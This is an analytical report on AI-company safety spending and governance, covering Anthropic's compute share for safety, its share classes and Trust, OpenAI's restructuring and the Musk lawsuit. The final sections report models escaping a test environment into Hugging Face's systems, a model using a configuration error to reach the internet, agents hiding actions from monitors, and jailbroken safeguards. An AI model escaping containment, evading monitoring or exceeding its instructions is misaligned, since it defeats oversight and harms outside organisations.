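By the end of June 2026, customers were paying for nearly everything Anthropic did, including safety research. The clearest sign of this is its bank balance. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to thezvi. In November, the listing and a private sale of shares to six technology companies, including its suppliers Broadcom and Alphabet, together raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal.

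### Safety's share

Anthropic can pay for a great deal of safety research, but it has told investors little about how much it spends. The September draft of its prospectus gave no figure. In it, the company said that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that the returns on safety were unclear, according to Hindustan Times. The Standard's account of the November amendment covers computing commitments in detail but gives no figure for safety spending either.

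In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. This is the best public number, and it comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026 proposing that developers report how they allocate their computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety's share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

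The 6% is a share of research computing only, so it excludes salaries and the computers that serve customers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that some safety research depends more on people than on machines, so the true share of effort may be higher. The figure also covers a single week, which may not be typical.

The figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. The company called it conservative because work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability, but someone still has to judge which projects advance both equally. In 2023 Anthropic argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, "really" was safety research, although the method also makes models more useful and easier to sell. If the company still classifies such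 work as safety, part of the 6% goes to safety work that customers would have demanded anyway.

Outsiders have found it hard to separate safety work from capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities work, because companies would otherwise relabel their projects as safety. Anthropic's rule for ties also leans toward the capabilities label, but Anthropic applies the rule to its own work.

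Suppose that a third to two-thirds of the third quarter's $10 billion computing bill went to research, and that the July week was typical. Safety research then used roughly $200 million to $400 million of computing power that quarter, or 1.2% to 2.4% of revenue. Over a year, this comes to $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion before salaries. Even the lower figure is more than four times the British, American and Open Philanthropy sums combined. So Anthropic very probably spends more on safety research than any charity could, but only a few cents of each dollar it earns. Whether that is a "meaningful part" depends on whether one compares it with other safety budgets or with the rest of the company.

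Money can also reach safety work through the company's owners. thezvi lists a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund among Amodei's examples of the company's sacrifices. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 5% was worth about $55 billion, enough to pay for several decades of safety computing at the rate just estimated. It is unclear how much the fund will spend on AI safety, and a slowdown that halved Anthropic's share price would also halve the fund's value.

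### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because the 20% applied only to OpenAI's computing power "to date". If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new. Spread over four years, the pledged computing could have become a minor expense even if OpenAI had delivered all of it.

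By most accounts OpenAI did not keep its computing pledge. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Later that month Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, reported that the team had never received anything near the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike's public statement fits their account.

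OpenAI once promised a high figure but does not appear to publish a current one to compare with Anthropic's 6%. Anthropic's figure is low, and nobody outside the company can fully check it. The day before Anthropic released its measurements, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Such reports help outsiders see what went wrong, but not how much the company spends on preventing it.

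### When the share stays the same

Growth should help safety research, since 6% of a large budget buys more than 6% of a small one. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of research computing and spends 6% of it on safety, and that the budget then grows tenfold:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | $0.6 billion | $6 billion |
| Capability | $9.4 billion | $94 billion |
| Gap | $8.8 billion | $88 billion |

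Safety researchers have ten times as much money as before, but the gap between the two budgets has also grown tenfold, from $8.8 billion to $88 billion. To keep the gap at $8.8 billion, the developer would have to raise safety's share of the combined budget from 6% to almost 46%.

It isn't obvious whether the amount spent on safety research matters more than its share of total spending. If safety research consists of general problems that researchers solve once, such as how to detect that a model is lying, the amount matters more, and a tenfold increase is very good news. If every gain in capability brings new dangers to investigate, the share matters more, and increasing spending at a constant share makes no progress. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a method that works on today's models may fail on a model that recognises when people are testing it.

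AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a remedy that doesn't require settling this in advance. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, and the government would adjust that minimum as it measured how capable the models had become. To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety, auditors would check that the companies published nearly all the code and results from the safety allocation. A company would then gain little by mislabeling its research, since its rivals could read the results.

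### Does the company speed up the race?

The accounts can't show whether Anthropic's research does more good than its presence does harm, but there is some evidence on each side. In its review, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. On benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the company appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause and guessed that the main cause was Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

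METR cautioned that the faster pace might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. METR also noted that the finding concerns Anthropic's own speed, and that rivals might have moved just as fast without it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company had cut details from METR's report partly for commercial reasons and partly because they risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently believes that its discoveries would speed up its rivals if they got out. It keeps such research private, as it did in 2023, but a company that sells its models cannot keep everything private. Other developers can pay for a model's answers like any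 other customer and train their own systems on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, and it is unclear how much of its revenue comes from the practice.

Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argues that a safety-minded company that builds AI anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI", though he accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried. Albergotti (2025), who reports the remark in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also thinks the concern of Anthropic's leaders is sincere. Their sincerity may strengthen Shapira's point, because a cynical company would do less to make AI development respectable.

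On the other side, Anthropic publishes its research and hopes rivals will copy its practices. This helps only if rivals pay attention. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the company never explained why they would. He also found no discussion of the incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face, and thought that a company claiming it would resist those incentives should justify the claim at length.

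Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much good a third company would have to do to offset the harm of joining the race. In his scenario, a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and the chance falls back to 54% if all three devote 25% of their computing power to safety research instead of 5%. Anthropic reports devoting 6%. A new competitor would therefore roughly offset the harm if it persuaded every lab, itself included, to make that change. The scenario leaves out any special skill at safety research, so one brilliant result could overturn the calculation. Still, it suggests that the premise needs a large effect on the whole industry, and a good research team inside one company is unlikely to be enough.

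### Computing power bought in advance

Revenue may pay for safety research while also making it harder to slow down. To serve its customers and train new models, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The contracts run as far as 2045. The total excludes a planned $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's, because those deals have no fixed amounts.

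Delaying a product for safety costs a developer more when its computing bill is fixed. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion of revenue, $70 billion of computing costs and $20 billion of other costs, for a profit of $10 billion, and a safety delay then costs it a fifth of its sales. If it pays for computing only as it needs it, the computing bill also falls by a fifth, and it still makes $4 billion, which is $6 billion less than it expected. If it has to pay the whole $70 billion regardless, it loses $10 billion, which leaves it $20 billion worse off than it expected.

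Anthropic could nevertheless afford a slow year. At its third-quarter level, revenue would total about $68 billion over twelve months, roughly what its computing commitments require. Its other costs ran at about $5.5 billion a quarter, excluding the donation charge, so it would be about $24 billion short. It had around $239 billion after the listing. But if revenue never grew again, the cash would run out in about 2030, with half of the commitments still to be paid. Revenue could also fall during a pause as customers moved to newer models elsewhere.

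A company's commitments to pay for computers are less of an obstacle if slowing down means doing less capability research with the same computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies shift computing power from capability research to other uses, mainly serving customers. In their illustration, capability research uses 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it uses 20%, and serving customers uses 51%. The think tank IFP suggests a similar shift towards customers, new applications or safety research if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. The company would still pay for every computer it had ordered, but it could earn money from more of them.

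Anthropic's third quarter shows that moving computers from research to customers could be profitable for a time. The company had more demand than it could serve and paid a premium for extra capacity, so each computer it moved would have saved it money. The saving would last until a rival released a better model and customers began to leave. Half of Anthropic's commitments fall due after 2030, so it needs to keep those customers for much longer than it can expect to with any one model.

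## Charters, trusts and courts: what binds a company to its mission

Shareholders will object whenever a developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers holds back a product. Corporate law determines whether the directors may hold it back anyway, and whether anyone can force them to when they would rather sell it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the same statute applies to both, but they have set up very different governance structures under it.

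### What Delaware law requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are free to spend money on safety as long as they can plausibly connect it to the company's long-term profit. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against the founders of the classified ads website craigslist, who had tried to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from gaining influence. The founders argued that they were protecting the site's culture of serving its users, but the court held that directors of a for-profit company can't openly choose a policy that gives up shareholder value for other people's benefit.

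Delaware created the public benefit corporation in August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), a guide for lawyers. Directors of such a company must weigh other people's interests and a stated public benefit alongside profit, so they could openly make the argument that failed for craigslist.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter assigns no weights to these interests. Suppose a board can release a model now and earn $5 billion, or test it for three more months, earn $3 billion and lower the risk of serious misuse. A court will accept either choice if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The law therefore allows the board to give up $2 billion for safety but doesn't require it to. Owning the company's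 shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a director whose shares would gain from the early release may vote for it.

Only shareholders can enforce the balance. The directors owe no duty under the statute to the people their decisions affect, so someone harmed by a misused model might sue for negligence but could not sue the directors for giving her interests too little weight. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, so listing the company lowered the threshold to $2 million and made such a suit far easier to bring. A few safety campaigners could now pool enough money to qualify. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it would cost about $17 billion at its early 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

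Winning a suit is harder than qualifying to bring one, because the court applies the same lenient test whichever way the directors decided. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for honest mistakes. That can include failing to balance competing interests, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A shareholder who won might therefore get a court order but no damages.

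The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. The report has to contain objective facts and an assessment of success, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The statute doesn't require an outside audit. An AI developer could choose to measure serious incidents, or it could report success based only on the number of safety papers it publishes.

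A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Until 2020 this took two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. It now takes a proposal from the board and a simple majority of those votes, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires more. Whoever controls the board and enough votes can therefore end the legal commitment.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes, and the family behind the New York Times has done the same. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's arrangement with both. Anthropic has gone further than most of its predecessors by separating control of the board from control of other votes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its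 prospectus, sets out five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share on ordinary matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of votes on ordinary matters | No |
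| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | No |

The board has seven seats, and the Trust's Class T share elects four of them. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the total however many new shares the company issues. The founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. Their total share of the vote is above 50.1%, because they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, going by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

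The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, any four of the seven can decide how to use the share, so the other founders can outvote Dario Amodei. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That weakens their personal reason to put profit first, though a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still gains from a high share price.

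Anthropic intends the Trust to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, trustees served one-year terms and chose their successors. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove him, it would have to persuade the directors it had elected, or replace them with others who would do it.

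The Trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it looks. After a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would use their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic had included an override from the start. In 2023 it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and critics worried that Amazon and Google, or an investor who bought enough shares, might use it. If thezvi is right, investors can no longer use that power on their own, but the founders can if enough employees agree.

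Founder control ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times. During those years, two founders or even one could direct the majority of ordinary votes. The employees' Class E shares expire together with the Class F share, which would leave the Trust in charge of most of the board with no founders to overrule it. At that point, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will also split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so that nobody can replace the whole board at once. thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world, in which case the Trust would reach its full strength only after the most dangerous decisions.

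Anthropic warned investors that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt its business, even in the long run, and that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, The Straits Times reports. It also warned that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. These warnings protect the company if it puts its purpose first, but they don't commit it to doing so.

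### If public shareholders object to a delay

Suppose that Anthropic's board holds back the model from the earlier example for three months, at a cost of $2 billion, and the public shareholders are furious. They could sue, but they would lose if the directors had studied the risk and had no conflict of interest. At the next election they could vote on only three of the seven directors, and the founders could outvote them. A hostile bidder who promised to release the model could not take over the company without the founders' support. The shareholders could sell their stock. If enough of them did, the lower share price would hurt employees, who are paid partly in shares, and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but it would not reverse the decision.

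The delay is safe from the public, but the founders could reverse it. They could replace only three directors by themselves, which isn't a majority, but if thezvi's reading is correct, they could win over enough employees to overrule the Trust.

The Trust and public shareholders would have the same powers if the board released a dangerous model too early. The Trust could replace four directors, but only if the trustees heard about the danger in time, understood it and were willing to fight the founders. Shareholders could bring the same weak lawsuit. People the model might harm would have no say. The structure makes caution no easier than haste, so its value for safety depends almost entirely on who the founders and trustees are.

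Critics doubt that the right people hold these positions. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes the Trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and says that at least one director the Trust chose has shown no visible interest in existential risk. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI, though Narasimhan knows an industry in which a company must prove that a product is safe before selling it.

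Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, objects that shareholders could do "nothing" if the managers failed. He compares Anthropic's purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which he thinks gave way to commercial impulses as the company grew. He also asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had stopped being devoted to safety and tried to use their board majority. If thezvi has read the prospectus correctly, the founders would probably win as long as the staff stayed loyal.

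Anthropic responds that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This has some merit, because a safety decision that costs billions needs people who understand the technology and whom the staff will follow. OpenAI's board once had more formal independence from its chief executive than Anthropic's board has, but it lost control within a week.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

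Under OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure, the nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and OpenAI advised investors to view their contributions in the spirit of a donation. No investor could elect a director, not even Microsoft, which had committed around $13 billion.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the board came under pressure to take him back from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

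OpenAI's board still had its legal power, but it gave in because it would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any employees. OpenAI had protected its mission against investors' votes, but investors and staff could still leave, and both had a great deal of money at stake.

The episode is an imperfect test of a costly safety decision. The board named no dangerous product and explained very little. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A board that had pointed to a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. But any board that halts a valuable product should expect similar pressure.

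Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not. Anthropic's directors can still dismiss Amodei, and the Trust elects most of them. But Anthropic's founders and employees could apparently get their way by voting, while OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign. This makes Anthropic more stable, though it also gives the same groups that prevailed at OpenAI a legal right to overrule the board.

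### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares without a limit on profits. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to issue such shares by turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It needed to restructure soon because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made up to half of a $40 billion funding round conditional on its doing so.

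The open letter *Not For Private Gain*, published in April 2025, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart, whose work with Luigi Zingales on amoral drift describes a similar danger. They argued that the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to humanity, which the attorneys general could enforce on the public's behalf. In a public benefit corporation, the directors would only have to balance humanity's interests against investors' interests, and only large shareholders could sue them. The signatories believed no payment to the nonprofit could make up for this, because its purpose was to control the technology safely and it could not buy that control back.

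OpenAI replied that it couldn't raise enough capital under the old structure and that the change would create one of the richest charities in history. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it said the nonprofit would stay in control, dropping the part of the plan its critics objected to most. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The restructuring also removed the limits on profits. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.

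The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions that go well beyond Delaware's statute:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
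- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The first condition replaces balancing with a strict priority. In the earlier example, directors who followed it would have to ignore the $2 billion and ask only whether the delay served the mission. They could still decide that it did not, because they sincerely believed humanity would benefit more from the technology if OpenAI stayed ahead of its rivals. The directors also have some room to decide which questions concern safety. Few would dispute that a model's ability to help build weapons is a safety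 question, but directors might treat a launch date as a commercial matter.

The committee's power to halt a release is the most concrete safeguard in either company's structure, because it doesn't depend on the company's managers agreeing that there is a problem. But the committee is part of a board whose members, apart from Kolter, nearly all sat on the company's board too when the restructuring took effect. Two directors who sit on only one board cannot outvote the rest, so directors who sit on both would have to overrule a decision they had just made for the company. The power explicitly covers releases, but some dangers arise when a company trains a model or uses it internally.

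The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI also gives it a financial reason to avoid delays. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion, and a fall in OpenAI's value would leave the Foundation with less to spend on charity. Anthropic's Trust has no such conflict because its share carries no economic rights.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, went to court to enforce its original purpose. He accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity". Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed from their positions and the restructuring reversed.

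Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. A nine-person jury in Oakland reached that verdict in less than two hours. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, had testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company and that it had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit. They were describing the nonprofit's wealth, which could grow even if the company became less careful.

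Musk had three years to claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years to claim unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so he could not rely on harm before August 2021 for the first claim. He argued that he had not understood what OpenAI was becoming until 2023, but the jury found that he had known enough by 2021.

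Deadlines like these make it hard to enforce a mission that a company abandons gradually. A donor can show little harm after the first small step, and by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline may have passed. The attorneys general are in a better position. California's has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets and doesn't need to be a donor.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI also brought an appeal over the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Unless a higher court revives Musk's claims, the 2025 restructuring will stand, and the agreement with the attorneys general will remain the main way to enforce OpenAI's mission from outside the company.

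### Protection from investors, insiders and rivals

Anthropic has protected its mission from investors' votes about as thoroughly as a listed company can. Investors could still refuse to invest more, but after the listing it has enough cash to operate without new funding for some time. Axios expected some investors to value the stock less because of the company's legal form, but Anthropic's record offering suggests that any discount was modest. Investors may admire the mission, or they may not expect it to cost them much.

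OpenAI's investors cannot elect directors either, but they have a better record of getting what they want. They helped bring Altman back in 2023, and two years later they removed the cap on their profits. The nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company too if the attorneys general had not intervened. This is the best evidence in either company's history that an outside enforcer can protect a mission from investors, but it also shows how much that protection depends on who holds office. California's attorney general obtained a promise that OpenAI would remain in the state, so he was looking after the state's economy as well as the mission.

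Denying shareholders control doesn't always help safety. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through shares with extra votes, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. The company had spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's public shareholders would be just as powerless if they wanted a slower release and its founders did not.

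On paper, OpenAI's mission is better protected against insiders than Anthropic's. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, and public officials can go to court if the company breaks its agreement with them. Anthropic's main check on its founders is a Trust that they can probably overrule with the staff's help. This matters little if the founders stay as committed to safety as they say they are, and Anthropic may then be able to act faster and more decisively than a divided company. But the structure was supposed to protect the mission even if the company's leaders changed their minds, and it does this only weakly while the founders are there.

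Neither company's structure does much to relieve the pressure of competition. In the economic models, a company delays when it cares enough about harm to strangers to accept losing customers. A charter can give power to people who care that much, but it can't stop the customers from leaving. OpenAI's 2018 charter, most of which Amodei wrote while he worked there, did include a provision for this problem. OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies, and no rival has qualified so far.

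## What companies did when safety cost them money

OpenAI has never had to keep its promise to stop competing with a careful rival, so nobody knows whether it would. But in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic faced decisions in which choosing safety would mean losing money or time immediately.

An expensive decision is strong evidence of a safety mission only if a company that wanted only profit would probably have decided differently. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to have a real safety mission or not. The developer then pauses training after its models break into another company's computers. If 90% of companies with a mission would do the same, and 60% of companies without one would too because they fear lawsuits, the observer should raise her estimate only from 50% to 60%. If the developer instead turns down a contract that half of the companies with a mission would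 refuse, but only a tenth of the others would, her estimate should rise from 50% to 83%. These percentages are only illustrative, but the comparison shows why a decision's commercial motive matters as much as its cost.

Delaying a model's release is expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by about four months, so a developer that held a model back for that long might find customers using a similar one for free.

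### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The pledge applied regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did, except in extreme emergencies.

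Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now expects to hold back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

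The change cost Anthropic nothing and freed it from an obligation that could have been very expensive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* replaces the pledge with public goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and policy. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but would not oblige it to stop training.

Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which have revealed things it had good commercial reasons to hide. In its August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap affected 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This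 candour is some evidence of a safety mission. A pledge that Anthropic would have broken under pressure might also have been worse than none, because governments and rivals could have relied on it. But the old policy gave outsiders a clear standard, and Anthropic removed it before anyone could see whether the company would meet it.

In April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies had therefore made their caution depend partly on their competitors before the incidents of summer 2026.

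### Releases despite warnings

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Someone soon found a way around the safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. According to *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), the problem had apparently been reported by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

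Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details. It also said it had seen a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. If that is right, the release did little harm. But Anthropic needed a new model to sell, which gave it a strong reason to see the evidence that way. Customers were using Fable 5 again by the end of August.

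OpenAI made a similar choice. On 7 August it concluded that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. In September it began to release GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests. Releasing a dangerous model with safeguards lets a company earn most of what it would earn without them, while removing some of the danger. Determined users keep finding ways around the safeguards, which limits how much danger they remove.

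### Staff who resigned

Employees see decisions that outsiders don't, and some have risked a lot of money by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over computing power that his safety team had not received.

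Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its pledge to pause. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", but didn't name a particular decision. Jacob Coxon, who accused both companies in September of gambling with people's lives, objected to the AI race as a whole.

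A resignation is good evidence of what the person believes but weaker evidence about the company, because contented employees stay and rarely write about it. The best-known complaints about OpenAI date from 2024 or earlier, while those about Anthropic came mainly in 2026, when its revenue was growing fastest. This timing fits the claim that pressure weakens a real mission better than the claim that the mission was never real, but with so few cases it could be chance.

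### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some training but continued smaller runs and tests (Fortune, 2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It lasted two weeks for the latest models OpenAI planned to release, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August.

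OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. It did estimate that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of computers, a developer using such a system could do only about 83% as much of that work as before (1 divided by 1.2). A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, and only once. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring, it will probably lose more work to it than it lost to the pause.

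The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI has since trained its frontier models without live internet access, and they practise browsing on stored copies of web pages (The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*).

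The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of the evidence that OpenAI stopped training, and for how long, also comes from the company.

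Even a company without a safety mission might well have paused in August. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or stop buying from it. OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the timing suggests the break-in was the main cause. The September pause is better evidence of a mission, because OpenAI said it had contained that incident, and a company that cared only about profit might have fixed the error and carried on training.

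OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, may have cost it more than either pause. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision in late September, about when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi judged that Anthropic would have the best product at least until OpenAI released its 6.2 models. If that is right, OpenAI gave up a chance to compete for the lead while Anthropic was preparing to go public. However, few businesses would want to give access to their systems to an agent that oversteps its instructions.

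### Anthropic's pauses

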